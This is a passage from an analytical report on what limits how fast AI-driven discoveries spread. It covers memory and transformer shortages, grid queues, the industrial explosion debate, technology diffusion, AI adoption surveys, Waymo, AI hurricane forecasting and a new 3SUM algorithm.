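The 2027 figure would be the first below a billion phones since 2012. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) already reports the steepest quarterly drop on record. Shipments of cheap phones are falling fastest. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Apple's shipments should fall by less than 3 percent in 2027, while Android shipments fall by almost 16 percent. The shortage hardly slows AI deployment,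 because AI companies can outbid other buyers. It mostly affects people who would have bought an inexpensive phone.

IDC expects no relief from the memory shortage until the second half of 2028, and some industry sources say 2029 or 2030, because new factories take years to build and bring into production. SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, is rushing to finish the first cleanroom at its new site in Yongin by February 2027 (Han, 2026, *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027*). The company announced the project in 2019 but started on the factory only in 2025, partly because of a dispute over water. Micron's extension in Hiroshima will not receive its equipment until the second half of 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility*). Its engineers will then have to qualify the process and raise the yield.

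Besides construction time, supply depends on how much companies are willing to invest. Memory makers lost heavily in the glut of 2023 and cut their investment, so they had little spare capacity when demand jumped. When a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes three years to open, its profitability depends on prices three years ahead. Better forecasts could have brought some of this investment forward, but only if the companies had believed them, and the recent glut gave them reason to doubt predictions of endless demand.

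### Grid connections, transformers and power lines

A large factory or data centre can use as much electricity as a city. Getting that power takes time because developers must get permission, queue for other organisations' attention or products, and then build. The table gives rough American figures.

| | Permitting | Queueing | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a solar farm to the grid | Runs alongside the queue | About three years for studies and a contract | One to two years |
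| Large transformer | Little | Most of a two-and-a-half-year wait | Some months in the factory |
| SunZia power line, New Mexico to Arizona | 17 years, including planning | Little | About three years |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two for one completed in 2008. For most of that time nothing is being built while the grid operator studies how the new plant would affect the lines around it and who should pay for upgrades. Most developers drop out, and when one does, the operator may have to redo the studies for the others. Of the projects that joined American queues between 2000 and 2018, only about one in five was running by the end of 2023.

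AI should be good at these studies, and in 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, began working with Google on tools to speed them up. But AI also makes it easier to apply for a grid connection. If developers file ten speculative requests instead of three, the queue could get longer even as each study gets faster, unless the operator charges enough to deter the extra requests.

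Factory capacity limits the supply of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Workers wind many of them largely by hand, around cores of a special steel that few mills produce. Like makers of memory chips, transformer manufacturers have been careful about expanding because earlier booms ended badly. More factories would solve the shortage within several years.

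Power lines take a long time mostly because so many people have to agree to them. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles that carries wind power, proposed it in 2006. They then had to change the route to protect a missile range and negotiate with many landowners and agencies. They got the last major federal approval in May 2023, started building that September and planned to put the line into service in 2026. Native American tribes sued over the route even after construction had begun. A cleverer planner might have found a better route sooner, but it could not have made everybody along the way agree. China built a 3,300-kilometre line from Xinjiang to Anhui in under four years, so construction does not explain most of SunZia's 20 years.

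Companies with enough money can sometimes avoid the grid. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a data centre in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days and brought in gas turbines on trailers to help power it. Local residents objected to the fumes. Other companies copied the idea, and by 2025 some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five years or more. The capacity limits in the two imaginary economies earlier in the report tend to work this way in practice, with the first few projects getting round one queue and later ones having to wait in another.

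### Replacing things that last for decades

In the battery example, owners replace only about a fifteenth of their cars each year, even when the factories and the power are ready. If an asset lasts *L* years, owners replace it at a steady rate, and every new one is of the new type, then the new type's share after *t* years is *t*/*L*.

That is the fastest case without early scrapping, and actual turnover is slower because new types do not take over the market immediately. If the new type's share of sales climbs steadily from zero to 100 percent over ten years, it makes up only a third of the fleet by the end of that decade, and the last old cars leave the road 15 years later. In Norway, electric cars made up 89 percent of new cars in 2024 but little more than a quarter of the cars on the road.

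Cars are fairly short-lived compared with other physical equipment. An airliner flies for about 25 years, a large transformer often lasts 40, and many houses stand for a century. But people replace most phones within four or five years. A discovery that needs only a new phone can therefore reach most people several times faster than one that needs a new boiler, even if both products go on sale at the same time.

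Owners don't have to wait for an asset to wear out. It makes sense to scrap a working machine when

yearly running cost of the old one > yearly running cost of the new one + yearly share of its price

An old car that costs $2,500 a year to run is worth keeping if a new one costs $1,000 a year to run and $3,000 a year to buy. If automated factories cut the purchase price by two-thirds, the new car costs $2,000 a year in total and the owner should switch at once. So cheap manufacturing would shorten this delay as well as the earlier ones. The size of the industry would then be the obstacle. Carmakers have enough factories to replace a fifteenth of the fleet each year. To replace it all in three years, they would need five times as many, and four-fifths of those would be idle in the fourth year. Investors would build the extra factories only if they expected to convert them to another use.

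### The case for an industrial explosion

The delays described so far apply if people build the factories, or at least if the number of factories grows at roughly its usual pace. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model this report described earlier, and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would end both conditions. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe a feedback loop in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories at a rising rate. Any shortage of factories would then be temporary, because the system would build more.

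Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Someone who has never wired a building could do it well with an expert AI watching through a camera and explaining each step, and similar help would improve the management of every site. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots take over the manual work, and robots, factories and power plants together can copy themselves about once a year using roughly today's physical technology. The third stage is nanotechnology, with microscopic machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

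If a stock of robots doubles every *T* years, its size after *t* years and its growth in one year are

size = starting size × 2^(*t*/*T*)

yearly growth = 2^(1/*T*) − 1

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 19% | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 41% | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 100% | 32 |
| 6 months | 300% | 1,024 |

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the doubling time to shrink. They rely on experience curves, the fairly regular fall in cost that manufacturers see each time their total past production doubles. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 80 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings would take about four and a half years, and the stock would be over a thousand times larger. The same arithmetic gives an infinite number of doublings in five years, so the pattern has to break at some point, and the dispute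 is about how much growth happens before it does.

The evidence for the yearly doubling in the second stage is much stronger than the evidence for the third stage, which draws on a comparison with biology. Duckweed can double in a few days, but it only has to copy itself, while an industrial system would also have to make trucks, chips and power lines on request. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials at any speed.

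In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how quickly an economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into making more machines. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and assumes no new technology apart from the AI and the robots. Robots are a minor expense in such an economy. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

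How fast the capital stock can double depends on how intensively factories run. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the technical version of the argument, gives two main estimates after allowing for costlier mining and construction delays. If factories run as they would in a national emergency, the capital stock can grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, which doubles it in about 1.2 years (0.693/0.59). If they never stop, it doubles in nine months. Binder estimates 20 months if people consume half of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that redesigning production around robots would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months.

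Long construction times do less damage to this argument than one might expect. Take a simplified economy with only one product, machines, where *a* is the growth rate with no delays and *L* is the average time between putting resources into a project and getting something useful out. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* = 0.8, the economy doubles in ten months if there is no delay. A six-month delay raises the doubling time to 14 months, and a four-year delay raises it to only about two and a half years. The doubling time rises by less than the delay because many factories are in progress at once.

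But the formula describes an economy that has already been growing like this for some time. At the start no projects are under way, so a four-year delay means four years of waiting. The formula also assumes that any number of projects can go ahead at once. A permit office that takes four years over each application but accepts all of them makes the explosion start later, but developers can allow for the delay by applying early. If the office can handle only 50 applications a year, output can't double every year, however capable the robots are.

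### Robots, minerals, energy and land

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That number has been doubling every six months, which would mean about 64,000 in 2026, but the trend is a poor guide because customers bought most of these robots for research or publicity. Robotic arms do far more useful work. Factories make about 570,000 of them a year, and at the recent pace annual production would take eight years to double.

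Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They expect building factories to take up much of 2028. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The part in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Current production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the reducers went into humanoids.

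The factory estimate could be too optimistic. It assumes that factories will produce about as many humanoids per square foot as car plants produce cars. This assumption is based partly on the target of one American factory, RoboFab, which aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year but currently makes 150 to 500. The estimate could also be too pessimistic, because the report assumes that ordinary people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build robots. A very capable AI might find a design that uses fewer reducers, or get a new reducer plant working in half the time.

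Ten million humanoid robots working around the clock would do the work of about 44 million people, only a little over 1 percent of the world's 3.7 billion workers. Matching the whole workforce would take six or seven more doublings, or six or seven years at one doubling a year. That would be extraordinarily fast, but the first half of that period would look fairly ordinary outside the robot industry.

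Minerals are a bigger problem for the speed of growth than for its eventual extent, and copper is the most worrying. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of it in all of history, and nearly all of that is still in use. Doubling everything that contains copper would require another 800 million tonnes, which would take 35 years to mine at the present rate. Doing it in four years would require almost nine times today's output. The ore also gets poorer as mining continues. It now averages about 0.5 percent copper, and *Part 1* estimates that this would fall to 0.37 percent after one doubling of the economy and to around 0.15 percent at ten times its present size. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

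Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so an economy can afford to spend several times more on it, and that aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Both points are good, but new mines are slow to open. The International Energy Agency found that they had taken over 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Much of that time is spent on exploration, finance and permits, which better AI and richer investors could shorten, but the six-month construction lag in Binder's main estimate looks very short for a copper mine.

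Energy probably limits the speed of the first doubling more than anything else. Power plants are expensive and the economy already uses a lot of them, so redirecting a few factories isn't enough. In Binder's model of the transition, doubling electricity generation takes about four years, and doubling it again takes about two more. China, which has built power plants faster than any other country, recently needed about 12 years to double its generation. Cheap oil would also run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If people refused to replace it with coal and gas, and relied on solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs, each doubling would take closer to two years than one.

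Land is hardly a constraint at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would cover about ten square kilometres. Solar farms need more room. At an average of 10 watts per square metre, they could supply all the electricity the world now uses from an area about the size of Germany. After eight doublings of that supply, they would cover more than half of the land on Earth. People would object long before then, but even three or four doublings would transform the physical world, and the solar farms would still fit in an area smaller than Australia.

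The tables may also miss a bottleneck inside one of their industries. A commenter on *Part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be one, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder doubted it but accepted that he hadn't looked in detail and that a large sector could conceal the problem. The memory shortage strengthens the commenter's point. Memory is a small part of the world economy and its makers have had strong incentives to expand, yet IDC still expects buyers to wait until late 2028. Reducers are a similar case. Such shortages end once new plants open, so they delay a doubling rather than prevent it, but an economy that doubled every year would keep running into new ones.

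People could also refuse to allow the factories. Binder thinks this would slow the explosion without stopping it, because the profits would be so large that some state or country would allow the factories. The gap between Shanghai's eight months and the years that Western projects spend on permits suggests he is right about how much places differ. But at first, a permissive country would still need memory chips from a few firms in Korea, the United States and Japan, and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Governments already restrict the sale of those machines to China, so for some years a few countries could slow an industrial explosion well beyond their own borders.

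## Adoption by firms, public bodies and households

Even when factories can make enough of a new product, firms, public bodies and households still have to choose it and learn to use it well. This can take longer than all the earlier stages combined. New York and London had power stations by 1881, and American factory owners could soon buy electric motors. But American manufacturing productivity surged only after the First World War, as David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

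### Why electric motors took forty years

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. According to History News Network, owners stacked the machines on several floors around it, and belts drove them all at the same speed. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if that was a bad place for the work.

Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts that drove the machines, which saved some fuel but little else. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, so owners whose old factories were still sound had good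 reason to wait. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and reached half only around 1920.

A brilliant adviser could have designed the better layout in 1885 and saved owners years of trial and error, but the old buildings would still have had decades of use left.

### How long countries have taken

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured the adoption of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, with an average lag of over a century for steamships but less than ten years for the internet.

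The average of 47 years includes poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the places that adopt first. The acceleration may also be weaker than it looks, because data like these include a recent invention only if it has already spread. If something invented in 1990 needs 80 years to reach most countries, economists can't yet include its full lag in their averages.

A technology can also arrive in a country long before many people use it. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) studied 25 technologies and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, but falling further behind in how much they used it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) measured how quickly countries converge in their use of the same technology. On average, the gap closed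 by 4 percent a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) offers an explanation that should also apply to AI. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and reorganise its records. This work is an investment, but the national accounts mostly don't count it as one.

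For example, suppose a firm's 100 employees make goods worth $20 million a year. For two years, ten of them prepare the firm to work with AI instead of making goods. Annual output falls to $18 million, but the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year the ten return to their old jobs, and output rises to $23 million. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent that year, although the firm produces only 15 percent more than it did at the start. The statistics understate productivity growth during the preparation and overstate it afterwards. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

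Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate this hidden investment. If investors value a firm at much more than the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment, part of the difference probably reflects its procedures and skills. After adjusting for such investments in computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity was 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. However, high share prices can also reflect monopoly power or investors' over-optimism, so the exact number deserves little weight.

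The J-curve also makes disappointing early figures hard to interpret. Measured productivity can stay flat because firms are preparing for large gains, or because the technology isn't much use. A 2018 version of the paper acknowledges the second possibility. Firms still have to prepare before they see any benefit, and better accounting wouldn't speed up that preparation.

### AI as a normal technology

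In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They call it "normal" because they expect it to spread in much the same way as other powerful technologies. They divide this process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for the essay.

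| Stage | Example | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | A capable model may not be reliable enough to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes may be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software that fits each user closely | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

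They also think that slow adoption holds back invention. Much of the knowledge a company relies on is in its employees' heads, so an AI system can learn it only on the job, once the company has started using the system. This argument is strongest for jobs such as management and nursing. It is much weaker for mathematics, where an AI can practise using a proof checker, as AI's recent record in the field shows.

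The limits are stricter where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such fields the use of AI lags decades behind the technology. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes its example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a hospital software company, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to introduce the next tool slowly, even if it doesn't need formal approval as medicines do.

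The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. If an agent processes 95 percent of invoices correctly but fails unpredictably, a person still has to check every invoice. If the agent can flag the doubtful ones, that person has to check only perhaps one in ten.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, addressed some misunderstandings, mainly the confusion of a product's release with its adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent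 in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

They also concede that there is a good reason AI adoption feels faster. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, but AI companies release new abilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

The "thinking" models also show how quickly some barriers can fall. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the right kind of model automatically, so users didn't have to learn to do it themselves. Use of the thinking models rose sharply.

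Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new AI breakthrough isn't evidence against their thesis, because the thesis is about what happens after breakthroughs. The best test is therefore what users do. AI has improved greatly since April 2025, so if capability alone drove adoption, we would expect large effects by now.

### How much people used AI in 2026

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every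 two weeks*. At that pace, it would reach 50 percent in about three more years.

The U.S. Census Bureau gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 3,000, so its overall figure for AI use mostly reflects small businesses. Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21 and 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. Later figures may be harder to compare with these because, after a presidential order, the survey began asking in October about "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts use among computing and publishing firms above 60 percent.

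Surveys of employees show a similar difference between trying AI and relying on it. The figures for any use and daily use come from Kemp's (2026) Gallup report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, and the weekly figure comes from Chalfant's (2026) *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. The last row comes from McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Measure, 2026 | Share |
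|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use it at least weekly | 28% |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| US businesses that used it in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Companies reporting any effect on operating profit | 37% |

McKinsey's 37 percent was no higher than the year before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years.

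So far, the figures on profits and jobs support Narayanan and Kapoor. The figures on use support them less clearly, since an increase from a sixth to a quarter of all businesses in eleven months is fast. The figures also can't show what companies will do with the newest models, because firms take time to buy and test a system, and the surveys cover the past.

### Why wide use can have small effects

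A rough formula connects the number of AI users with productivity:

time saved ≈ share of work hours that involve AI × share of those hours that AI saves

A study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The study estimated a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it.

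Suppose the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily use it for two hours of an eight-hour day. That is 4 percent of all work hours, and saving a quarter of those hours raises productivity by about 1 percent. Even if AI cut the time for that work to zero, the gain would be only about 4 percent, so larger gains require people to use AI for more of their work.

That usually requires changing how an organisation works. Suppose an employee at an insurance company uses AI to write a letter about a claim in two minutes instead of twenty. The customer still waits three weeks, because the claim also needs a surveyor's visit, a manager's signature and a place in the monthly payment run. This is like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the rest of the factory unchanged. To settle simple claims in an hour, the company would have to connect its AI to its records and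 payment system, decide which claims need a person, and change the jobs of many of its staff.

Kemp reports that frequent users told Gallup they spent less time searching and writing since they had started using AI, but most saw no change in how they worked with other people. In another Gallup poll, reported by Cawley (2026), 65 percent of workers said AI had improved their productivity, but their employers had gained less. Some of the time people save may go into longer breaks or better work, which would not show up in profits. The gains are also uneven. Jeffrey Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, finds that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already.

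In some fields, competition cancels out the gains from adopting AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many documents, each side also has to read twice as many, and their clients may be no better off. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in scientific research.

Automating many tasks doesn't always reduce the need for workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, yet according to Prospect it employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Cheaper and faster scans may even have increased demand for radiologists.

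### Waymo and the cost of rare mistakes

Driverless cars are a good example of AI that has to be reliable as well as capable. *Lab vs. Life* compares the driverless-car company Waymo with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of training. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, but Waymo had to find its mistakes on real roads, including some that its engineers would have struggled to predict. For example, its idle cars once crowded into a car park at night and kept honking at each other.

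| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google begins testing self-driving cars |
| 2015 | First ride on public roads with no driver |
| 2018 | Paid service begins near Phoenix, usually with a safety driver |
| 2020 | Anyone in part of the Phoenix area can take a driverless ride |
| 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| August 2024 | 100,000 paid rides a week |
| November 2025 | Freeway rides open to the public |
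| November 2026 | Over 500,000 rides a week, but California bans Waymo from freeways |

Getting from the first tests to a driverless service for the public took eleven years, and for much of that time the technology wasn't good enough. Better AI could have shortened this stage considerably. The next six years went mainly to gathering evidence, getting permission and adding cars, one city at a time. The service still provides only half a million rides a week, or about 70,000 a day, while Americans make roughly a billion trips a day.

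Evidence about rare accidents accumulates slowly. American roads see about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the arithmetic used for rare side effects in drug trials, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take nearly five years to drive that far. Ten thousand cars could do it in six months, but that would put ten times as many cars on the road before anyone knew how safe they were.

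There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of the more common accidents than human drivers do. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and most of the driving was on city streets, but moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't remove a difference this large.

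California barred Waymo from its freeways on November 11, 2026, after several of the company's cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its city service running. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) notes that one had no fix yet.

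A regulator has reason to restrict Waymo's cars on freeways after a few strange incidents, even though the cars have been much safer than the average human driver. That safety record came mostly from slower roads, so it is weaker evidence about freeways. Because Waymo's cars all run the same software, a flaw in it can also affect the whole fleet, whereas when one human driver misreads a construction sign, others usually don't. Keeping the cars off freeways may still cause more injuries overall if they are safer than human drivers there too.

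### If AI can deploy itself

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI would fit itself into people's work, which people have so far had to do for it. An excellent new employee becomes useful within weeks or months by watching colleagues, asking questions and reading old files, and the company doesn't have to rebuild its offices. An AI with the same abilities could do the same, and once one copy had learned the job, the company could give that knowledge to a thousand others. *Lab vs. Life* raises a version of this objection, suggesting that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to reorganise them.

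AI companies already use human staff for some of this work. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. Good engineers and consultants are scarce and expensive. If AI could do their work, every small firm could have a team of AI consultants and a month's free trial of the AI workers those consultants recommended.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is weaker against this argument than against most others, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but this doesn't show that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies. The figures for 2026 mostly describe AI that people have to direct and check, so they don't show how quickly firms would adopt AI that didn't need this supervision. Firms that have already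 connected today's AI to their records and payment systems would also find it easier to switch to better AI.

Competition would put pressure on firms that are slow to adopt AI. Suppose a new firm staffed almost entirely by AI offers accounting at half the usual price. If it starts with 1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year, it will have more than half after six years, even if no existing accountant ever adopts AI. If it doubles its share every three months, it will reach that point in a year and a half. The faster pace is plausible only where customers can switch easily and the firm doesn't need many new buildings or machines.

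An AI that deployed itself would therefore remove most of the delay from training and integration, which accounts for much of the J-curve. At the insurance company, the AI could connect itself to the records and payment system and work out which claims need a person. The company would still have to decide who pays when the AI wrongly rejects a claim. An AI developer could accept that liability, as Waymo largely does by running its own cars, and might do so to win customers if it were confident in its AI. But a developer or insurer will hesitate if one hidden fault could cause a million bad decisions in a day.

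Laws would also take time to change. Many countries require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription and human pilots to fly an airliner. Supporters of the argument point out that AI companies could lobby against such rules, or ignore them as Uber ignored taxi laws until its customers were too attached to the service for politicians to ban it. Passengers overlooked the broken taxi rules because they wanted cheap rides, but a death was much harder to overlook. After one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the state suspended Uber's tests. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

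How quickly people come to trust AI will depend on what kinds of mistakes it makes. If a thousand firms try an AI accountant for a month, they will have more than 80 years of combined experience with it, which is enough to reveal any common errors. They will learn much less about an error that happens once in ten thousand years of work, or about whether the AI would behave differently if it controlled more money. A more intelligent AI could help people design better tests, but they would have to trust its account of the results or find an independent way to check it.

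Some people will refuse AI even when they trust it. Parents may want a human teacher, and patients may want to hear bad news from a human doctor. A private firm that refuses AI may lose its customers to a cheaper rival, but public bodies rarely have rivals. Air traffic control in the United States still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious problems with keeping it. An AI could plan the replacement and train every controller to use it, but the government would still have to pay for it and agree to switch over while thousands of aircraft were in the air.

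## Discoveries that spread as software

A discovery that arrives as software doesn't need a factory or a grid connection. If users already have the right computers, it can spread as fast as people come to trust it. US government weather forecasters began using an AI model in its first season of public forecasts, while the country's air traffic controllers are still waiting for new equipment. But some discoveries of this kind have no practical use, at least at first. Others, such as a flaw in a widely used encryption method, create years of work for everyone who relies on that method.

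### Hurricane forecasts

AI weather models have existed since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind began publishing tropical cyclone forecasts in June 2025, TechSpot reports, and the US National Hurricane Center started using them in its official forecasts that year. Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new models usually take years to refine before forecasters use them.

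Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that used to take about a decade. By early September 2026, it was also predicting new storms' paths better than the official forecasts for the second season running (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). When Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

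The center could adopt the model quickly because its forecasters already compared several computer models before drawing a storm's official track. They could add the new one and give it little weight at first. People still issued the official forecast, so nobody had to decide whether to hand that job to a machine.

Forecasters also learn quickly whether a forecast was right. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, so a ten-day storm produces about 40, and forecasters can check even the five-day forecasts within a week of the storm's end. Waymo's evidence about fatal crashes builds up far more slowly. The 40 forecasts provide less evidence than 40 independent tests would, because a model that misjudges a storm on Monday will often make a similar error on Tuesday. Sudden strengthening is also rare, so a few seasons provide only limited evidence about it.

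Finally, the model needs hardly any new equipment. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and Google DeepMind has made it free to download. It still depends on satellites, balloons and aircraft to measure current atmospheric conditions, but governments had already paid for those. Like AlphaFold, it learned from decades of careful public records, in this case kept by governments and including nearly 5,000 past storms.

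People then have to act on the forecast, which takes longer. In October 2025 the model helped the center warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit the island. An extra day's warning gives people time to leave low-lying areas and move patients out of a hospital, if there are buses and shelters. An extra day isn't long enough to rebuild a weak roof or a sea wall. Better forecasts can therefore save lives within a season but do much less to protect buildings.

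### Why a famous algorithm saves no time

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades. Claude discovered it, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. One of the problems it solves is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers. The new one takes *n*^1.9992, so the improvement is

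*n*² / *n*^1.9992 = *n*^0.0008

For a list of a billion numbers, this comes to 1.017, a speedup of about 1.7 percent. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 32 years with the textbook method and roughly six months less with the new one. The real saving would be smaller, because the formula leaves out the overhead of the more complicated method. If each step took 2 percent longer, the new algorithm would be slower than the textbook one. Even ignoring overhead, it would be twice as fast only on a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

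The same paper lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. This won't make navigation apps faster either, because the gain is even smaller and the apps already use much quicker methods that rely on the structure of road networks.

Within theoretical computer science, however, the result spread immediately. Researchers had spent years proving that a faster method for one problem would give faster methods for many others, mostly as evidence that all of them were hard. Those proofs now show how to use the new algorithm to solve the other problems faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could therefore list improvements to many problems in the same paper, including one that biologists use to compare RNA structures. These improvements are all of theoretical interest for now.

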